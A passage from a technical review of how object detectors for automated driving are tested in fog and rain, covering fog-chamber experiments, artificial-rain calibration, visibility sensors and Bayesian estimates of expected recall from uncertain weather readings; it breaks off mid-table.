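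An axis in metres also shows how imprecise the usual names for fog are. Panwar and colleagues call a visibility of 165 metres "light" fog. The thickest fog in Foggy Cityscapes, a set of street photographs with simulated fog, has a visibility of about 150 metres. *Context-aware Bayesian Fusion for Multimodal Object Detection* (2026) covers visibilities from 75 metres down to 30. A claim that a detector works in dense fog could refer to any of these conditions.

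### Tests in fog halls

Simulated fog includes only the effects modeled in its formula. In a fog chamber, a camera records images through real droplets sprayed from nozzles, and an instrument can measure the visibility.

*Environment Setup and Model Benchmark of the MuFoRa Dataset* (Fadl, Schön et al., 2025) describes a fog and rain test in the indoor hall of CARISSMA, a vehicle-safety research centre in Ingolstadt, Germany. The team placed a dummy pedestrian, a car and a ball in front of a vehicle carrying cameras and lidars, at ten distances from 5 to 50 metres. At each distance they filled the hall with fog until visibility dropped to about 8 metres, then recorded for about ten minutes as the fog thinned and visibility rose to 100 metres. They also recorded rain at 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 mm/h, and dry air in bright, dim and dark conditions.

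They ran two detectors trained on everyday photographs, YOLO11x and DETR, and reported the confidence score each gave the dummy:

| Condition | Distance | YOLO11x | DETR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 50 m | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| Rain, 80 mm/h | 40 m | 0.51 | 0.87 |
| Rain, 80 mm/h | 50 m | missed | 0.83 |
| Rain, 100 mm/h | 40 m | missed | 0.87 |
| Fog, visibility 100 m | 20 m | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Fog, visibility 30 m | 10 m | 0.89 | 0.99 |
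| Fog, visibility 10 m | 10 m | 0.83 | 0.98 |

The last row is surprising because both detectors easily found the dummy at a distance equal to the visibility, where the fog formula leaves 5% of the contrast. A large figure close to the camera may be recognisable from a very faint outline, or the air between camera and dummy may have been clearer than the air at the visibility meter. Fadl and colleagues found that the readings fluctuated as the fog touched the cold floor and walls, and advise averaging over at least 30 seconds.

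These confidence scores can't serve as a recall profile because they rate the detector's certainty and don't measure the share of people it finds. The 20 pictures from each rain sequence are also nearly identical, since they show a single dummy standing still.

A detector's score varies more when the test includes few different pedestrians. In *Qualification of the PAVIN Fog and Rain Platform and Its Digital Twin*, Segonne and Duthon (2023) had 100 pedestrians in varied clothes walk the same route through a small street scene in the Clermont-Ferrand fog chamber of Cerema, a French public research body. They then scored an older detector, YOLOv3, on random groups of these pedestrians. The score varied by about 30% between groups of two and by less than 10% between groups of fifteen. Segonne and Duthon point out that the main current standards for automatic braking use a single certified dummy.

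The score combines precision and recall over all thresholds, much as mAP does, and a perfect score is 1. With the common matching rule, it was 0.90 in clear air, 0.85 at a visibility of 23 metres and 0.27 at 10 metres. It fell only slightly at 23 metres because the street scene was just 18 metres long, so most people in it kept a fair amount of contrast.

Small changes in visibility affected the score too. While the chamber was set to 23 metres, the real visibility drifted between 19 and 26. Under a stricter matching rule, requiring an overlap of 0.7, the score rose from 0.50 at 19 to 21 metres to 0.64 at 24 to 26. Labelling every picture with the chamber's setting instead of the visibility measured at that moment would obscure this difference.

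An earlier experiment in the Ingolstadt hall shows why each sensor needs its own profile. In *Safe Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather*, Sezgin, Vriesman and colleagues (2023) drove a white compact SUV from 20 metres away towards a fixed radar, lidar and camera. They tested in dry air, in fog with a visibility of about 8 metres and in rain of 16 and 98 mm/h, in daylight and in darkness. The radar detected the car in every condition, but in the heavy rain it also detected raindrops up to 11 metres away. The lidar's detections of the ground fell from about 14,000 in dry air to 8,000 in rain and 2,000 in fog. The camera detector's scores fell most in fog and were far lower in the dark in all weather.

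Sezgin and colleagues also measured the overall contrast of the camera images and found that it was highest in daylight fog. Whole-frame contrast is therefore a poor condition variable, even though fog reduces the contrast of each object.

### The length of the hall

Most of these tests took place in thicker fog than drivers usually encounter, because the halls are short. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a detector finds a pedestrian 80 metres away at a visibility of 125 metres, when the fog leaves 15% of the pedestrian's contrast. The Clermont-Ferrand chamber is only 30 metres long, so testers could put a dummy at 20 metres and thicken the fog to a visibility of 31 metres, which also leaves 15%. But the dummy would be four times as tall in the picture as the real pedestrian and easier to find, so the test would overestimate recall.

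Outdoor sprinklers allow tests over longer distances. In *REHEARSE-3D*, a 2026 dataset from the CARISSMA outdoor track, the rain extended up to 112 metres at 10 mm/h but only 56 metres at 25 mm/h, so testers still have to choose between heavier rain and a longer test distance.

Fogs with the same visibility can also differ in droplet size. *Benchmarking Image Sensors Under Adverse Weather Conditions for Autonomous Driving* (2019) describes two kinds of fog made at the same visibilities in the Clermont-Ferrand chamber, with droplets averaging 2 micrometres across in one and 6 in the other. Droplet size affects the direction light scatters, and so how much of the scattered light reaches the lens.

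The droplets in natural fog can change within minutes. *Imaging through fog using quadrature lock-in discrimination* (2021), which tested a way to pick out a modulated light through fog, reports different results in seemingly identical conditions, probably because wind blew trails of fog across the scene and changed the density and size of the droplets. Neither a chamber with still air nor the usual formula, which assumes even fog, accounts for this. *Generation of Synthetic Non-Homogeneous Fog by Discretized Radiative Transfer Equation* (2025) describes a simulation of patchy fog, but a tester who uses it has to decide how patchy real fog is.

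### Equivalent rainfall

Test curves for rain often use the sprinkler's setting as the axis. *Performance Testing for Sensors in Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), a feasibility study by NPL, Britain's national measurement laboratory, and a partner, found no facility that could control drop size or how the rain was distributed. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) brings together later measurements showing that the setting can differ from the rain that falls. A setting of 50 mm/h produced about 31 mm/h on the Ingolstadt outdoor track and 39 mm/h in Clermont-Ferrand. A laboratory that relied on the setting would overstate how much rain its detector could withstand.

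Sprinklers also produce many small, slow drops, while natural rain has larger drops that fall faster. In one experiment that Xia and colleagues describe, a lidar received fewer returns from a target as artificial rain increased, then more again at 120 mm/h. The experimenters attributed the increase to a change of nozzles, which altered the drops. On a performance profile, the same effect would look like the sensor recovering in very heavy rain.

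Xia and colleagues therefore calculate which natural rainfall a stretch of artificial rain best represents. They worked in a covered single-lane test facility, in an area of 2.4 by 7.2 metres under three nozzles, and proceeded in four steps:

1. At 45 points they measured the rainfall and counted the drops by size and falling speed with a disdrometer, a laser instrument made for this. The points formed five parallel lanes along which a sensor could look, and the team interpolated a sixth between two of them.
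2. They compared the drops at each point with natural rain of nearly the same intensity, taken from more than 10,000 one-minute records made over a year in Zhengzhou, China. This gave each point a realism score, which is higher the closer the drops are to natural ones.
3. They averaged the rainfall along each lane, using the realism scores as weights. The result is the equivalent rainfall.
4. They attached an uncertainty band, which starts from the variation along the lane. They widened it if the drops were unrealistic. They widened it again if a lidar's returns from a dummy 20 metres away fell outside the range recorded in natural rain.

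The weighted average is

R_eq = Σ wᵢRᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where Rᵢ is the rainfall at point i and wᵢ is its realism score. For example, if one point has 8 mm/h with a score of 0.6 and another has 16 mm/h with a score of 0.2, the equivalent rainfall is (4.8 + 3.2)/0.8 = 10 mm/h, while the plain average is 12.

All six lanes were measured at a single setting, which the facility calls drizzle:

| Lane | Plain average (mm/h) | Equivalent rainfall (mm/h) | Realism score |
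|---|---|---|---|
| I | 11.0 | 8.40 ± 0.95 | 0.49 |
| II | 15.8 | 13.19 ± 1.75 | 0.23 |
| III | 15.2 | 13.03 ± 1.55 | 0.25 |
| IV | 11.3 | 11.54 ± 0.31 | 0.43 |
| V | 6.4 | 5.48 ± 0.87 | 0.69 |
| VI | 8.9 | 8.28 ± 0.34 | 0.46 |

Two lanes about a metre apart can differ by more than a factor of two in rainfall. Xia and colleagues recommend lanes IV and VI, which have narrow bands and moderately realistic drops. Lane V has the most realistic drops, but the lidar received far more returns from the dummy there than in natural rain of the same intensity, so the lane's band widened from 0.38 to 0.87.

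The bands are probably too narrow. Rainfall along lane IV had a standard deviation of about 1.9 mm/h. With nine measured points, the standard error of a plain average would be about 0.6 mm/h, about twice the published 0.31. This may be because the calculation counts interpolated points as new measurements. The widening factors also depend on constants the team chose, so the bands aren't 95% confidence intervals.

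The check against sensor data used only lidar, so it doesn't show that a camera responds to artificial rain as it would to natural rain. The natural records also stop at 20 mm/h, which is the lightest rain in the Ingolstadt dataset, so the method can't yet rate the other four intensities. The approach is still better than reporting the sprinkler's setting, because a tester can plot each result on a rain profile with a horizontal error bar and see whether the uncertainty about the rain is large enough to move the edge of the operating envelope.

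### Calculated fog against real fog

Segonne and Duthon's results allow a similar comparison for fog. They added fog to clear-air pictures of their 100 pedestrians with the usual formula, using distances from a stereo camera and the visibility recorded in the fog chamber. Under the stricter matching rule, the detector scored 0.50 in the calculated fog and 0.56 in the chamber's fog.

Around a visibility of 23 metres, the score in the chamber changed by about 0.03 per metre, so a gap of 0.06 corresponds to about two metres. Calculated fog with a visibility of 23 metres was therefore roughly as hard for the detector as chamber fog with a visibility of 21 metres. Segonne and Duthon think a better estimate of the veil's brightness would reduce the difference. An error in this direction is safer because the profile would slightly underestimate accuracy. Nobody has shown that the error keeps the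 same size or direction at 125 metres.

Scores in artificial fog were a poor predictor of scores in real fog in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025). Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues tested many models that label every pixel of a street scene, using both artificially disturbed pictures and photographs of real bad weather. Averaged over all the artificial disturbances, the correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.759, where 1 means that the scores lie on a straight line. The correlation was 0.867 for snow but only 0.349 for fog, so scores in artificial fog account for about 12% of the variation in scores in real fog. An overlay of frost predicted the scores in real fog better (0.680) than artificial fog did.

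The fog effect in that study is standard and ignores distance, so depth-aware fog might do better. Even a high correlation doesn't guarantee an accurate profile, though. If every model scored 0.2 lower in natural fog than in artificial fog, the correlation would be perfect, but every profile would be 0.2 too high.

Mohamed and Huang tested whether training on calculated, depth-aware fog helps a detector in natural fog. They trained a detector on 270,000 photographs from Waymo, a self-driving car company, once in clear weather and twice with calculated fog. The fog-trained versions did better than the clear-weather version in calculated fog, but slightly worse on 1,140 photographs of natural fog, where they had mAPs of 0.063 and 0.059, compared with 0.065 for the clear-weather version.

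The fog-trained versions had an mAP of about 0.32 in calculated fog with a visibility of 150 metres, five times their score in natural fog, so the calculated result would have been a very poor forecast. Fog is probably not the main reason for the gap. The natural photographs came from another region and another camera, and when Mohamed and Huang trained a detector on part of that collection, it reached 0.255 on the rest. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of fog from that of an unfamiliar camera and unfamiliar streets, but this hardly matters for premise 2, because the prediction fails either way. A profile should be measured on pictures from the same camera and kind of road that the system will use in service.

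Such tests are still needed when simulated fog looks realistic. Mohamed and Huang showed 22 people pairs of foggy images, with one image in each pair from their own method and one from an older method that tints the fog. People chose the new method's image as more realistic 93% of the time. But detectors trained first on either kind of image, and then on natural fog, had almost the same mAP (0.272 and 0.279).

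A direct test of premise 2 would need photographs of natural fog with the visibility recorded, so that each one can be placed on the axis. Such data are scarce, and Panwar and colleagues report that the main public collections of real foggy driving scenes have no calibrated fog levels. *Fog-FWL* (November 2026), a lidar dataset, covers only artificial fog and nearby vehicles, and leaves natural fog for later. *Impact of UK Weather on Autonomous Vehicle Radar, LiDAR and Camera Vision* (2026) notes that some outdoor lidar studies in fog have had a visibility meter on site, so the measurement is possible.

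Fog researchers could copy a design from rain research. *Impact of Environmental Conditions on YOLOv8-Based Traffic Sign Detection* (2026) compares simulated and natural rain on the same stretch of road, with the same camera and the same list of signs. Both kinds of rain lowered detection well below its clear-weather level. Because the road and camera were the same, any remaining difference is mostly due to the rain, though the natural rain fell on a different day, with different light and traffic.

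An easier check compares only the images. *CrowdCC* (2026), a test of crowd-counting software, adjusted its artificial rain and snow until certain measures of image appearance fell within the middle 80% of the range found in real bad weather. This rules out unrealistically strong or weak effects, but according to the paper, it doesn't show whether the accuracy results carry over to real weather.

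### What a single number leaves out

Two mornings with a visibility of 125 metres can differ in ways that affect a detector, and the most important difference is probably the light. Mohamed and Huang measured the brightness of the veil in more than 2,000 daytime photographs of real fog. On a scale from 0 to 1, it averaged 0.64 in one collection and about 0.85 in another. At night there may be no even veil, only light from headlights scattering off the droplets.

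Rain can affect the detector through wet surfaces as well as through the air. Fadl and colleagues noticed reflections of the car on the wet floor, which they think could lower the detector's scores. Drops also collect on the windscreen, and how many depends on the rainfall, the wipers and the car's speed.

Weather also changes how people behave. Mohamed and Huang point out that streets are emptier in fog. In rain, people open umbrellas, which hide part of the body. In Segonne and Duthon's clear-air test, pedestrians carrying large objects such as an open umbrella, a cardboard box or a snowboard scored 0.48 under the stricter matching rule, compared with 0.74 for people without accessories. A rain profile measured on an empty-handed dummy would therefore be too high.

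A profile with several variables answers part of this objection. Distance is a good second variable because recall can then be recalculated when people are nearer or farther away than in the test photographs. Suppose that at some visibility a detector finds 95% of pedestrians within 40 metres and 60% of those farther away. If 70% of the people in the test photographs are within 40 metres, the measured recall is 0.845, which meets a requirement of 0.80. On a road where only 40% are that close, recall falls to 0.74, which doesn't, even though recall in each distance range is unchanged. A system that stores the two recall values separately can slow the car until it can stop within 40 metres, where the detector finds 95% of pedestrians.

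An axis is useful only if the car can measure it while driving. Any car can tell day from night, so those can have separate profiles, but no ordinary car measures droplet size or counts umbrellas. Testers can include umbrellas in the test about as often as people carry them in real rain. For droplet size, they can measure one curve with small droplets and one with large ones, and give the car the lower of the two. The envelope then shrinks to the conditions in which the detector meets its requirement in both kinds of fog, so the car would sometimes raise the flag even when the detector was working well enough.

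## Estimating the weather during operation

A profile plotted against visibility is useful only if the car can measure or estimate the visibility around it. Weather services have measured visibility accurately for decades, but with stationary instruments. A car can carry a small version of one, or estimate the weather from its existing cameras, lidar and radar.

### Visibility meters

The reference instrument is the transmissometer, which airports install beside runways. A lamp shines at a receiver a fixed distance L away, and the receiver measures the share of the light, T, that arrives. Because T = exp(−βL),

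β = −ln(T)/L

If the lamp and receiver are 30 metres apart, 41% of the light arrives when visibility is 100 metres, and 96% when it is 2,000 metres. Dirt that blocks 1% of the light lowers a reading of 100 metres to 99, but a reading of 2,000 metres to about 1,630. The instrument therefore works best in thick fog, and KNMI, the Dutch weather service, uses its readings only up to 3 kilometres. Because dirt makes the reading too low, which is safer than too high, Vaisala (2016), which makes these instruments, calls them fail-safe.

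A transmissometer needs more distance between its lamp and receiver than a car has room for. If they were one metre apart, fog with a visibility of 100 metres would remove only 3% of the light, and dirt that blocked another 1% would lower the measured visibility to 75 metres.

A forward-scatter sensor is more practical than a transmissometer and costs less. It shines a lamp into a small volume of air next to the instrument and measures how much light the droplets deflect towards a receiver, at an angle of about 33° in KNMI's sensors. KNMI uses it for visibilities up to 50 kilometres. However, the scattered light has to be converted to β, and the conversion depends on what is in the air. Dirt on the receiver also reduces the light it collects, so an uncorrected sensor would overestimate visibility, which is dangerous for a car.

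Transmissometers and forward-scatter sensors placed side by side usually agree to within 10% to 20%, but these comparisons tend to use data from steady fog. Strickland and Bloemink (2025) compared a new transmissometer with an older one and with forward-scatter sensors at KNMI for about a year, and strictly filtered the data to keep only stable fog. In drifting fog, two accurate instruments a few metres apart can give different readings because they are measuring different air.

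### Rain sensors

Many cars have a rain sensor behind the windscreen to control the wipers. It sends infrared light into the glass at an angle that reflects it off the outer surface to a detector. Raindrops on the glass let some of the light escape, so the detector receives less. The sensor reacts quickly, but it measures water on a few square centimetres of glass, while a rain profile requires the rainfall rate in millimetres per hour.

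The amount of water on the windscreen depends heavily on speed. If the glass slopes at 30° to the horizontal and the drops fall at 6 metres a second, it collects about four times as much water at 108 kilometres an hour as when the car is parked, ignoring the drops that the airflow carries over the roof. Software can correct for speed, but the wipers and dirt on the glass also affect a rain sensor's reading. The sensor is probably accurate enough to tell light rain from heavy rain, but not to find an exact point on a test curve.

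### Visibility from the camera

Fog reduces contrast with distance, so a camera can estimate visibility by watching how quickly contrast fades. It needs to see the same object from at least two distances, because a pale coat in thin fog can look the same as a dark coat in thick fog. If an object has brightness I₁ at distance d₁ and I₂ at a shorter distance d₂, the fog formula gives

β = ln[(I₂ − A)/(I₁ − A)] / (d₁ − d₂)

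where A is the brightness of the veil. For example, if the veil has a brightness of 200 and a dark tree trunk has 152 at 40 metres and 112 at 20 metres, β is ln(88/48)/20 = 0.030, and visibility is about 99 metres. If the software wrongly takes the veil to be 210, it calculates 114 metres. A 5% error in the veil therefore causes a 15% error in visibility.

Ding, Mota and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Fog Parameters from a Sequence of Stereo Images*, reduce this error by calculating everything at once:

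1. Mapping software uses a stereo camera to track fixed points in the scene and measure their distances.
2. The system records the brightness of every point that appears in at least four frames. It needs at least 15 such points.
3. It searches for the values of β, the veil and each point's clear-air brightness that together best fit the recordings.
4. It repeats the calculation after the car has moved at least five metres.

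They tested this method on three sets of simulated driving scenes with visibilities from 30 to 80 metres. The average errors in β were 6%, 9% and 18%, compared with 52% to 76% for an earlier method that estimates the veil first. An 18% error can still matter, because an estimate of β that is 18% too low would put a true visibility of 110 metres at 134 metres. The example car's envelope ends at 125 metres, so the car would not raise the flag unless its software allowed for the error.

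Ding and colleagues also recorded 52 drives in natural fog near Edinburgh. Their estimates followed the fog when it suddenly thickened along the road, but they had no reference measurements, so the error in natural fog is unknown. The method covers only daytime fog. They also had to calibrate the camera in a laboratory because its automatic brightness processing would otherwise bias β.

Neural networks can estimate visibility from a single picture, but they may fail on pictures unlike those in their training. Mourning, Wang and Murray (2025), in *AIR-VIEW*, collected 147,182 pictures from 444 aviation weather cameras in North America that stand next to visibility sensors. They trained four networks on several collections and tested each network on pictures like those it had learned from and on the weather cameras. The results for ResNet50, a general-purpose design that did about as well as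 the specialised ones, were:

| Training pictures | Average error on similar pictures | Average error on weather cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated fog, visibility up to 250 m | 1.6 m | 7.6 km |
| Foggy Cityscapes, visibility up to 600 m | 36 m | 7.7 km |
| Real webcams | 2.0 km | 6.0 km |
| Weather cameras | 2.8 km | – |

The first two rows are a harsh test, because a network trained only on fog with visibility up to a few hundred metres can't be expected to recognise a visibility of 16 kilometres. The last row is more worrying because, even when trained on weather-camera pictures, the network had an average error of 52% of the true visibility, against a benchmark of 20% from a US aviation research programme. The collection also provides little evidence about the fog that matters to cars, since only 28 of its pictures have a visibility below one mile.

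*Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions*, a 2021 survey, notes that most camera methods sort visibility into classes dozens of metres wide instead of estimating a distance. If one class ran from 100 to 150 metres, the example car could not determine from that class whether visibility was above or below its 125-metre limit.

### Lidar and radar returns

Fog droplets near a lidar reflect some pulses straight back, which Sezgin and colleagues saw in the Ingolstadt hall as a ring of false points around the sensor. Fog also weakens pulses on their way to distant objects, so fewer points come back from far away. In *MUSES* (2024), a driving dataset, an average scan had 62,862 points in clear weather and 41,377 in fog. The share from beyond 40 metres fell from 12.66% to 3.28%, so the number of distant points fell by about 83%.

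A system could use a drop like this as a sign of fog, but the number of points also depends on the scene. An open field returns fewer points than a street lined with buildings, and puddles deflect pulses away from the sensor. In principle, a lidar can calculate visibility from the strength of the light that fog droplets return, but according to the 2021 survey this is of limited practical use because the laser power must be adjusted very finely.

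*On the Importance of Quantifying Visibility for Autonomous Vehicles under Extreme Precipitation* (2022) estimates visibility in snow from lidar data in real time. It defines visibility as the distance at which a beam has a 50% chance of reaching an object without hitting a snowflake. Visibility was about 40 metres in calm snowfall and 5 metres in a gust during a heavier storm. The meteorological definition uses a 5% chance, so engineers could not use these distances directly with a curve plotted against meteorological visibility.

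Radar is almost useless for measuring fog because fog barely affects it. Panwar and colleagues left the radar data in their driving scenes unchanged because any simulated fog effect would have been an artefact. Radar can detect rain, but only close to the car. Sezgin and colleagues' radar picked up drops 11 metres away in heavy rain and about 5 metres away in light rain. They tested only two intensities, so it is unclear how finely the radar could grade rain between 16 and 98 mm/h.

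### Asking a vision-language model

A vision-language model answers questions about pictures in words, so a car could simply ask it what the weather is. Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026), in *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, tested four such models on 232 road features and conditions, 12 of them types of weather, with ten pictures of each. The share of weather pictures that each model labelled correctly was:

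| Model | Weather | All conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4o | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Molmo-72B | 0.32 | 0.45 |

With only 120 weather pictures, the differences between the top three models may be due to chance. The pictures were easy, since Ünal and colleagues chose ones that showed each condition clearly, mostly in daylight. They conclude that an overall recall of 0.73 is too low for a car to rely on such a model alone, and suggest using it to check routes in advance. All four models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

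GPT-4o's recall across all conditions depended heavily on the prompt, rising from 0.40 with a simple list of labels to 0.73 with five specialised prompts that asked it to reason step by step. But those five prompts used about 24,000 tokens (pieces of text) per image, not counting the image itself, and Ünal and colleagues see this as a problem for speed and cost.

A better model would still give a label such as "heavy rain", but reading the curve requires a number. The model may be more useful for conditions that have no instrument to measure them, such as wildfire smoke.

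### Weather stations, forecasts and other cars

Weather stations have accurate instruments but can be in the wrong place. Waymo's *What’s in the forecast* (2022) gives the example of a station at 3,553 feet on Mount Umunhum, south of San Francisco. Most clouds in the area lie between 1,500 and 2,500 feet, so the station can be in clear air above them. Many other stations are at airports, and the weather at San Francisco's airport can differ considerably from that in the Sunset district on the city's Pacific side.

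Waymo uses its cars as weather stations. Engineers combined data from the cars' lidar and other sensors with measurements from visibility sensors to estimate the visibility around each car numerically. The fleet's combined estimates form a map that tracks fog as it moves in from the Pacific and burns off later in the morning. The fleet also detects drizzle that the local weather radar misses. According to Waymo's *A fog blog* (2021), some test cars carried extra instruments to study the density of fog droplets.

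A map like this can warn a car about fog that another car met a minute earlier, which the car's own sensors can't do. It works only where there are enough cars and the fog hasn't moved since the last one passed. Waymo's account does not give the difference between the estimates and the visibility sensors' readings, so outsiders can't judge whether the estimates are accurate enough for a performance profile.

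Forecasts and official warnings cover whole cities and can come too late. In May 2026, a sudden storm flooded roads in Atlanta before the National Weather Service had issued a flash-flood advisory. Waymo uses these advisories as one input to its weather monitoring. The city's newspaper, AJC (2026), reported that a Waymo car carrying one of its journalists drove into a flooded road at normal speed. Waymo had already recalled nearly 4,000 cars that month over a software fault that could let them drive into standing water.

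Waymo also suspended its Bay Area taxis in November because a storm was forecast, a week after several had stalled in heavy rain (L.A. Times, *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms*, 2026). Forecasts work well for deciding whether to suspend service, but a car can't use them to detect fog around the next bend.

### Fog 80 metres ahead

Suppose a car is driving in air with a visibility of 2,000 metres. A bank of fog with a visibility of 50 metres begins 80 metres ahead, and a pedestrian is standing 20 metres inside it. Seen from the car, the pedestrian keeps only 27% of their contrast, because the clear air leaves 89% and the fog leaves 30% of that. The bumper sensor correctly reads 2,000 metres at the car, which would imply that the pedestrian keeps 86%.

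The car reaches the fog in 2.7 seconds, and the sensor reading starts to fall only then. With one second to react and firm braking, the car needs about 94 metres to stop, so it would enter the fog before it could slow down enough. A weather station several kilometres away would have the same problem, and its reports would also arrive with a delay.

Averaging the sensor readings adds to the delay. At 30 metres per second, the 30-second average that the Ingolstadt team recommended would cover 900 metres of road. A shorter average reacts sooner but causes more false alarms.

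A camera or lidar is better placed to detect fog ahead because it looks along the road. But Ding and colleagues' method assumes that fog is even within the area it maps, so its estimate of β would probably fall between the values for the clear air and the fog bank. To find the edge of the bank, software would have to estimate β separately for each stretch of road, with fewer points for each. Without these estimates, a car could limit its speed whenever fog banks are likely, for example after a report from another car.

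### Weather and the state of the sensor

Svediroh and Zalud argue in *Real-Time Autonomous Vehicle Sensor Performance Assessment in Adverse Weather Conditions* that a car must detect dirt, glare and low light as well as rain, fog and snow. A visibility meter on the bumper can't detect mud on the camera's lens.

Measuring visibility with the camera doesn't automatically solve this. Suppose an even film on the lens removes 40% of the contrast throughout the picture. In the tree-trunk example, the differences from the veil shrink from 48 and 88 to about 29 and 53. Their ratio stays the same because the film, unlike fog, has the same effect at every distance, so the formula still gives a visibility of 99 metres. That estimate is correct, but the detector receives a much worse picture than the profile assumes.

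Sezgin and colleagues built a monitor that estimates how well each sensor is working instead of identifying the weather. For the camera, it measures the contrast, sharpness and brightness of the picture and uses if-then rules to rate the camera as good, moderate or poor. To develop the rules, they based the correct ratings on how well a detector recognised a test car. The monitor gives the radar and lidar a separate rating for every two metres of distance, since rain may disturb the first few metres and leave the rest usable.

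Cleaning the sensors can help identify why contrast has dropped. Waymo's cars have used wipers and puffs of air for this, and Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) also describes heating elements. If contrast recovers after cleaning, the problem was on the lens, and otherwise it may be in the air. Cleaning takes time, so the car should drive more cautiously in the meantime.

### When one camera does both jobs

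If the fog estimate comes from the same camera that feeds the detector, one fault can disable both. For example, the camera's image might freeze on a clear, empty road just before the car enters fog. The detector would keep receiving that image, and the visibility estimate would stay high. Tesla's poor-visibility warning relies only on the car's cameras, so it is exposed to this kind of fault.

When a single cause makes both the detector and the weather estimate fail, engineers call it a common-cause failure. Suppose each fails on 1% of foggy drives. If the failures are independent, both fail on 0.01% of those drives. If a tenth of each one's failures come from a shared cause, both fail on about 0.11%, or 11 times as often. Using a separate camera for the weather estimate helps if the detector's picture freezes, but not if both cameras are behind the same dirty windscreen.

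Thick fog can make both the vision model and the weather estimate fail. In one of Ding and colleagues' simulated towns, the mapping software lost track of the scene at a visibility of 30 metres, so their method produced no estimate. The system can detect a missing estimate and raise the flag, which would be correct in this case. A wrong estimate that looks normal is harder to detect.

The argument for the camera is that it measures the disturbance the model receives. A bumper sensor doesn't detect a low sun, a smeared lens or the brightness of the veil, all of which can affect the detector. However, the lens-film example shows that a visibility estimate from the camera can miss disturbances too.

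For both reasons, it is better to use a camera together with a sensor that works differently. A forward-scatter sensor complements a camera in fog because its signal gets stronger as the fog thickens, while the camera's gets weaker. The simplest way to combine them is to use the lower of their two visibility estimates. If the scatter sensor reads 2,000 metres and the camera 150, there may be fog ahead or dirt on the lens, and the car should slow down in either case. If the scatter sensor reads 80 metres and the camera 1,000, the camera's estimate may have failed, or the bumper may be in the spray from a lorry.

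Using the lower of two sensors' readings also increases false alarms. If each sensor independently reads far too low 2% of the time, the combined reading is far too low almost 4% of the time. A car with three or more sensors could ignore a single outlier, but it would then also ignore a fog bank that only the camera can see.

*Weather Condition Estimation in Automated Vehicles* (Wymenga, 2018) proposes a separate weather classifier for each sensor and a final step that combines their results, so that engineers can replace a sensor without rebuilding the rest. The design uses only sensors on the car, on the grounds that an automated vehicle can't depend on outside data for its safety. A fog warning from another car or a weather station could still lower the car's estimate of visibility, but a report of clear air should never raise it.

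## Calculating expected accuracy from an uncertain reading

When a visibility sensor reads 100 metres, the true visibility could be 50 or 200 metres. Averaging accuracy on the performance profile over all the visibilities possible given the reading, weighted by how probable each one is, therefore gives a better estimate than looking up the accuracy at 100 metres.

### Averaging over the possible conditions

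In symbols, the expected accuracy is

E[a|z] = Σ a(c)·p(c|z)

Here z is the sensor's reading, c is a possible true condition, a(c) is the accuracy on the profile at c, and p(c|z) is the probability of c given z. The sum runs over all possible conditions.

Take an invented detector with a recall of 0.90 at a visibility of 200 metres, 0.75 at 100 metres and 0.40 at 50 metres. The sensor reads 100 metres, and its errors leave these probabilities:

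| True visibility | Recall | Probability | Recall × probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 m | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.225 |
| 100 m | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.375 |
| 50 m | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.100 |
| Expected recall | | | 0.70 |

A plain lookup at 100 metres gives a recall of 0.75. The average is lower because the curve bends, so recall is 0.15 higher if the fog is thinner than the reading but 0.35 lower if it is thicker. On a straight stretch of the curve, the gain and the loss would cancel, and the lookup would equal the average.

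There is also a one in four chance that recall is only 0.40. If the requirement were 0.65, the average would meet it, but the detector would fall far short in a quarter of such cases. The system should therefore keep the probabilities as well as the average.

The formula works for any kind of evidence. Becker, Weiss and Hübner (2026), in *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling*, use it for a monitor that uses the detector's own internal signals. They point out that it gives the overall average when the evidence is uninformative, and the exact curve value when the evidence identifies the condition. Confusing two conditions with similar curves adds little error to the estimate. A sensor therefore needs to be precise only where the profile is steep.

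### Where the probabilities come from

Bayes' rule gives the probability of each condition from two things that developers can measure:

p(c|z) = p(z|c)·p(c) / Σ p(z|c′)·p(c′)

The first, p(z|c), is the probability of a reading z when the true condition is c. It describes the sensor's errors, and developers can estimate it by running the sensor beside a reference instrument. The second, p(c), is how common the condition is. The sum in the denominator covers all conditions and makes the probabilities add up to 1.

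In the example, suppose the sensor reads 100 metres 60% of the time when the true visibility is 100 metres, and 30% of the time when it is either 50 or 200 metres. If the three visibilities are equally common, multiplying each rate by 1/3 gives 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1 for 50, 100 and 200 metres. Dividing these by their sum, 0.4, gives probabilities of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25.

Thick fog is usually rarer than thin fog, though. If 60% of foggy driving is at 200 metres, 30% at 100 and 10% at 50, the same reading gives probabilities of 0.46, 0.46 and 0.08, and the expected recall rises from 0.70 to 0.79. Developers therefore need weather records for the roads and seasons in which the car will drive. A cautious developer could repeat the calculation with several plausible sets of frequencies and use the lowest result.

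Clear air complicates the calculation because it is common. Suppose that fog covers 2% of driving time and that spray from lorries makes the sensor read 100 metres during 0.5% of clear driving. About 38% of 100-metre readings would then occur in clear air. Including these clear-air cases raises the expected recall to almost 0.80, but spray thick enough to cause a false reading may also affect the camera. It would be safer to leave clear air out of the average unless a second sensor confirms that the air is clear.

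Visibility is continuous, so a real system would use many more than three values. *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty* (Kläs, 2018) describes a standard technique for this, suited to inputs from calibrated sensors with known errors. Software draws many values at random from the probability distribution, runs the calculation on each and measures the spread of the results. Kläs warns that computing time may limit such methods. This is a problem if each draw requires running a large neural network, but a performance profile is a short table, and a thousand lookups take almost no time.

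### Repeated readings and biased sensors

If a second reading also says 100 metres, the software can apply Bayes' rule again, with the probabilities from the first reading as its starting point. Each reading doubles the odds of 100 metres against either alternative:

| Readings of 100 m | P(200 m) | P(100 m) | P(50 m) | Expected recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
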